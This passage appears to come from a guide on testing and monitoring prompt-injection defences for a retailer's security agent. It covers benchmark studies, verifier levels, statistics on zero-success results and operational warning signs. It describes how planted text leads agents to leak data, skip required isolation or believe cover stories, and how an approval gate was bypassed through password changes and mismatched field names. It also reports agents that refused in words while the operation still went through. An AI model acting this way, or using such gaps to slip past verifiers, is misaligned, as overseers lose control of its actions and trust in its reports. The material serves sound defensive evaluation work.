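Each attack case also needs a clean version. *The Framing Gap* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent behaves safely on the clean page and leaks data on the poisoned one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) runs the same model on harmless documents and subtracts its failure rate on them from the attack success rate. Like Shah's harmless logs, these controls separate the agent's own mistakes from failures caused by the attack.

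Published benchmarks can supply many of the attacks. LogJack covers logs, *MCPTox* covers tool descriptions, and *MemForm* (2026) covers the poisoning of memories as an agent forms them. But LogJack and *MCPTox* count harmful actions, so the retailer will have to write most of the omission cases itself. Past incidents in which its policy required isolation are a good source. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared platform for comparing defences.

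The tests should run on an isolated copy of the system. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept file changes inside a temporary directory and sent outgoing data to a receiver on the same machine, but did not count this containment as one of the agent's defences. The retailer could likewise keep its real verifier and replace the response platform with a stand-in that only records commands.

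### What to record in each trial

For every trial, including the controls, the tester should record:

1. what the agent proposed, with the target and all other details;
2. whether the verifier passed, changed or refused it, and under which rule;
3. what took effect, according to the target system's own records;
4. which legitimate work the agent failed to finish.

The first two records distinguish the model's resistance to an attack from the verifier's. If the agent never proposes an unapproved restore, the trial has not tested the approval rule. A script can test the rule by sending forbidden proposals straight to the verifier, which is how He and Yu tested their gateway.

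The third record has to come from the target because an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) cites tests of six agents that, at rates of 8% to 18%, refused a request in words while the operation went through. The verifier's log is not enough either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) warns that a review step can record a rejection and still leave the action possible. A benchmark's official checks can also miss attacks, as they did for 11 of 75 in a test run that Yin audited.

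Crashes and timeouts need their own category. If the retailer counted a timeout as a failed attack, an unreliable agent would look secure. *PACE* (2026) reports technical failures as a separate rate and removes a result from its main table if that rate exceeds 5%.

Small differences in the amount of legitimate work completed are easy to misread. In a comparison Jarmak describes, one coding set-up beat another by 0.054 points on a small group of tasks, but the lead shrank to 0.0035 after three runs of each. One run with the verifier and one without therefore cannot establish that the verifier reduces completed work by a few percentage points.

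### Replayable traces

A trace is the record of everything that happened in a run. It is replayable if another person can recompute the conclusion from it and check each claim, without trusting the first analyst or running a language model again. AgentTriage, published in October 2026, produces such conclusions in four steps:

1. An adapter for each agent framework records events in a common format. They include incoming text, tool calls and results, and decisions by safeguards or people.
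2. Ordinary code joins each request to its result through a shared call number. It never assumes that two events are connected because they happened close together or contain similar text.
3. The code traces the path from the input to the action that matters for the policy.
4. It compares that path with a policy fixed before the run. Each claim in the conclusion must cite the events that support it, and if required evidence is missing, the outcome is "unknown".

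Each action gets one of five statuses: attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown. Suppose the retailer's agent requests an unapproved restore while the backup system happens to be offline. AgentTriage classes this as an attempted attack because no safeguard stopped it, whereas a simple test would count it as a success for the defence because nothing was restored.

Ying and colleagues captured all 159 applicable runs across five agent frameworks. Their method got both the complete diagnosis and its mandatory evidence right in 85.8% of the 120 cases that reviewers had judged independently, 17.5 percentage points more than the best alternative (95% interval 9.2 to 25.8). Only 3.6% of the method's claims lacked support.

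Recomputing the same answer does not show that the trace is complete. If the agent acts through a route that the adapter does not monitor, the action does not appear in the trace. Two of the five frameworks also lacked their own call numbers, so the adapter had to assign them.

AgentTriage cannot, as it stands, detect when an agent omits a required action. Its policy lists the authorised actions and the conditions for each, but none of its outcomes covers an omission. If the retailer's agent wrongly closed an alert and did nothing else, the trace would look like harmless inactivity. The retailer should therefore record the required actions for each test case in advance and check the trace for them.

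### Two zeros with different causes

Yin, also writing in October 2026, argues that two defences with the same attack success rate can offer very different guarantees. The paper sorts defences by what their decisions rest on:

| Level | What the decision rests on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own judgment or statement | The model believes the planted text |
| L1 | Rules that people wrote, such as keyword lists | The attacker rewords the text, or the rules have a gap |
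| L2 | Objective records, such as approvals logged by the platform | Someone forges a record, or an attack falls outside what the check covers |
| L3 | A method that provably enforces one property, such as confining an agent to certain resources | The threat lies outside that property |
| L4 | The same for a whole well-defined domain | The threat lies outside that domain |
| L5 | Complete verification of everything | Impossible in general |

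A system has the same level as the weakest part involved in its decisions. The retailer's approval check would be an L1 rule that uses an L2 record. If the verifier accepted the agent's claim that approval existed, the check would drop to L0.

Yin tested two pairs of defences on an agent running DeepSeek-chat. One pair combined a keyword filter with a prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions. The other required an approval recorded by the platform and checked each call's details against fixed limits. The test used 30 harmful scenarios, each with 12 attack variants, and 20 harmless scenarios.

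| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks after which the agent proposed the harmful call | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt and keyword filter | 0% | 23.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Approval gate and fixed limits | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |

With the approval gate, the agent still proposed the harmful call about half the time, but planted text could not create the approval that the call needed. With the prompt and filter, the agent usually proposed nothing or left out details that the call needed. No attacks succeeded in that setup, but this depended on how this model happened to behave, and the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

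Yin tried to break the hardened prompt with seven rounds of stronger attacks and failed, so the claim that it is fragile depends partly on another test. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 4.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 1.9% with the hardened prompt and 0.5% with the approval gate. The difference between the two defences could be due to chance. On AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks, the gate made no measurable difference.

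All three attacks that got past the gate on the banking tasks changed a password. The gate checked recipients, and a password change has none. Yin also found that the gate looked for recipients under field names that AgentDojo's email tool did not use, so the check never ran on emails, and nothing reported an error. A result of zero can therefore also mean that a check never ran, so each rule needs at least one test in which the verifier has to refuse.

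The paper's findings suggest that model-based verifiers can be unreliable. Yin had two small models judge lists of proposals in a fixed format. The smaller model cited nonexistent items 21 times, while the larger one never did in 30 rounds. But the totals contradicted the model's own list in 33% of the smaller model's verdicts and 40% of the larger one's. In one round, a judge rejected all 54 proposals. A verdict in the right format can still be inconsistent, so code should check that it refers to real items and that its parts agree.

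The levels have weaker support. Two language models applied the scheme and agreed on 20 of 22 security defences, but they came from the same model family, and no other people rated the defences. Their agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the levels could still be wrong.

### What no successes can prove

In LogJack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the planted command in none of 160 trials. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

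$$
(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}
$$

For *n* = 160, the limit is 2.3%. But the 160 trials were 32 attacks run five times each. An attack that fails once against a model will probably fail again, so the repeats add less information than new attacks would. If each attack has *m* repeats and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the trials are worth about

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}
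$$

independent ones.

| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent trials | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 53 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 32 | 10.9% |

All 160 outcomes are identical, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation or determine which row applies. Resampling the data does not help. In *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), one model had no successful attacks, so every resample also gave zero and the paper reported no meaningful interval for that model. When some attacks succeed, *PACE* resamples whole tasks so that related attacks stay together.

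Read cautiously, the LogJack result therefore puts the upper limit near 11%. To lower it to 1%, the retailer would need to run about 370 distinct attacks and have all of them fail. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if all 129 were independent, the upper limit would be 2.8%, and the result would not cover logs or tool descriptions.

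A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous, because an outsider can send requests to the shop all day. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, so repeating them raises the success rate more slowly. In VentureBeat's figures for the graphical interface, the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, but eight independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have reached about the same level.

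Trials can also affect one another. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports more than 6,000 hostile emails, none of which extracted the secret. But when the assistant read emails in batches, a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval had to give each email a fresh context. The assistant had also noted in its memory that the emails were probably a security exercise.

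Starting each trial in a fresh context makes trials comparable, but it can miss weaknesses that appear only in long sessions. *When Consent Outlives Context* found that the attack success rate was 35 percentage points higher after a long history than in a fresh session for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 11 points higher for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every attack in both conditions. The retailer should run some tests in which every trial starts from the same saved copy of a long session.

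Repeating an identical proposal to a deterministic verifier adds nothing, so its tests should vary the action, target, approval and evidence.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Attacks with different wording may be essentially the same attack. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that training on a larger collection of attacks could produce a weaker defence. Their paper introduces a training method called PIPETTE, and *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the experiment.

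The researchers ran two automated red-teaming tools against the small model Qwen3-4B. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks not used in training either copy. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection followed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller collection did so in 11. A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute the pattern at least partly to tools that find one successful technique and keep rewording it.

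*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same three institutions, provides more direct evidence. The researchers added automatically generated attacks, most of which followed two templates, to a model's training data. The model got better at resisting similar attacks, but the attack success rate for a type it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

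Repetition also distorts test results. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, point out that a success rate measures how often a system breaks but not in how many ways. They cite a comparison of two search methods in which the one with the higher success rate (45.5% against 40.0%) found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the other found 81.

Their argument for testing many techniques can be written as an inequality. Let *R<sub>c</sub>* be the share of scenarios in which the agent withstands a determined attacker who uses only technique *c*. If a test covers a set *S* of all the techniques *C*, then

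$$
\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c
$$

The agent is at least as vulnerable as the worst result in the test shows, and more vulnerable if the test leaves out the technique that works best against it. When a supplier tells the retailer that its agent survived thousands of attacks, the retailer should ask how many techniques those attacks covered and how the agent did against each one.

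### Why fixed tests look too good

Developers can tune a defence until it passes a published test, but a real attacker can adapt to the defence. Geng and colleagues note that many defences first reported as effective later proved weak on more varied data and attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a good defence from a better one.

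He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed attacks with adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence, on seven existing defences and an undefended model. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive attacks. Part of that increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks covered only 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

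In Yin's results, the keyword filter let through 20% of fixed attacks and 47% of adaptive ones, while the approval gate let through none of either. Fixed tests are least reliable for checks that interpret the attacker's text. ActGuard's verifier is one such check, and it has been tested against only one template addressed to it, which was untuned.

The retailer can keep a fixed set of tests to check whether an update has broken anything. Before allowing the agent to act alone, it should also ask experienced testers to attack an isolated copy, and should report how many attempts they made. *Cortex* (2026) counts an attack that someone revises over several rounds as a single trial with a fixed budget. Counting each round separately would make the sample look larger than it is.

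### Signs that the boundary has failed

Once the agent is in service, the most useful evidence comes from comparing records that different systems keep.

| Sign | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The backup system shows a restore that the verifier never passed | The agent has a route around the verifier |
| An action took effect after the verifier refused it | The verifier's decision does not control the tool |
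| Two restores used the same approval, or the duty manager does not recognise it | Someone reused or forged the approval |
| Sensors recorded an outsider running commands, but the alert is closed and the host is still connected | The agent omitted a required isolation |
| The reason for closing an alert appears only in text that a visitor supplied | The agent believed a cover story |
| The agent suddenly closes far more alerts, or refuses work it used to complete | A model, tool, memory or learned rule has changed |
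| More traces end in "unknown" | Logging has broken, or someone has interfered with it |

Some of these have innocent explanations. For example, a jump in closed alerts may follow a faulty sensor update. But a restore without a matching verifier decision is serious even if it was harmless, because a later one may do damage.

A rule that never fires is harder to interpret. There may have been nothing to catch, as with SOCpilot's isolation rule, or the rule may check a field that no longer exists, like the recipient check in Yin's gate. The retailer can find out which by sending a staged case through the live system every month, using a spare server and a restore request with no approval. The verifier should refuse the restore, require isolation and record both decisions.

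If the staged case fails or the records show a bypass, staff should stop the agent from acting alone and save the traces before anyone changes the system. The fixed rules or an analyst should take over containment. Staff should then reopen the alerts the agent has closed since the last staged case that passed.
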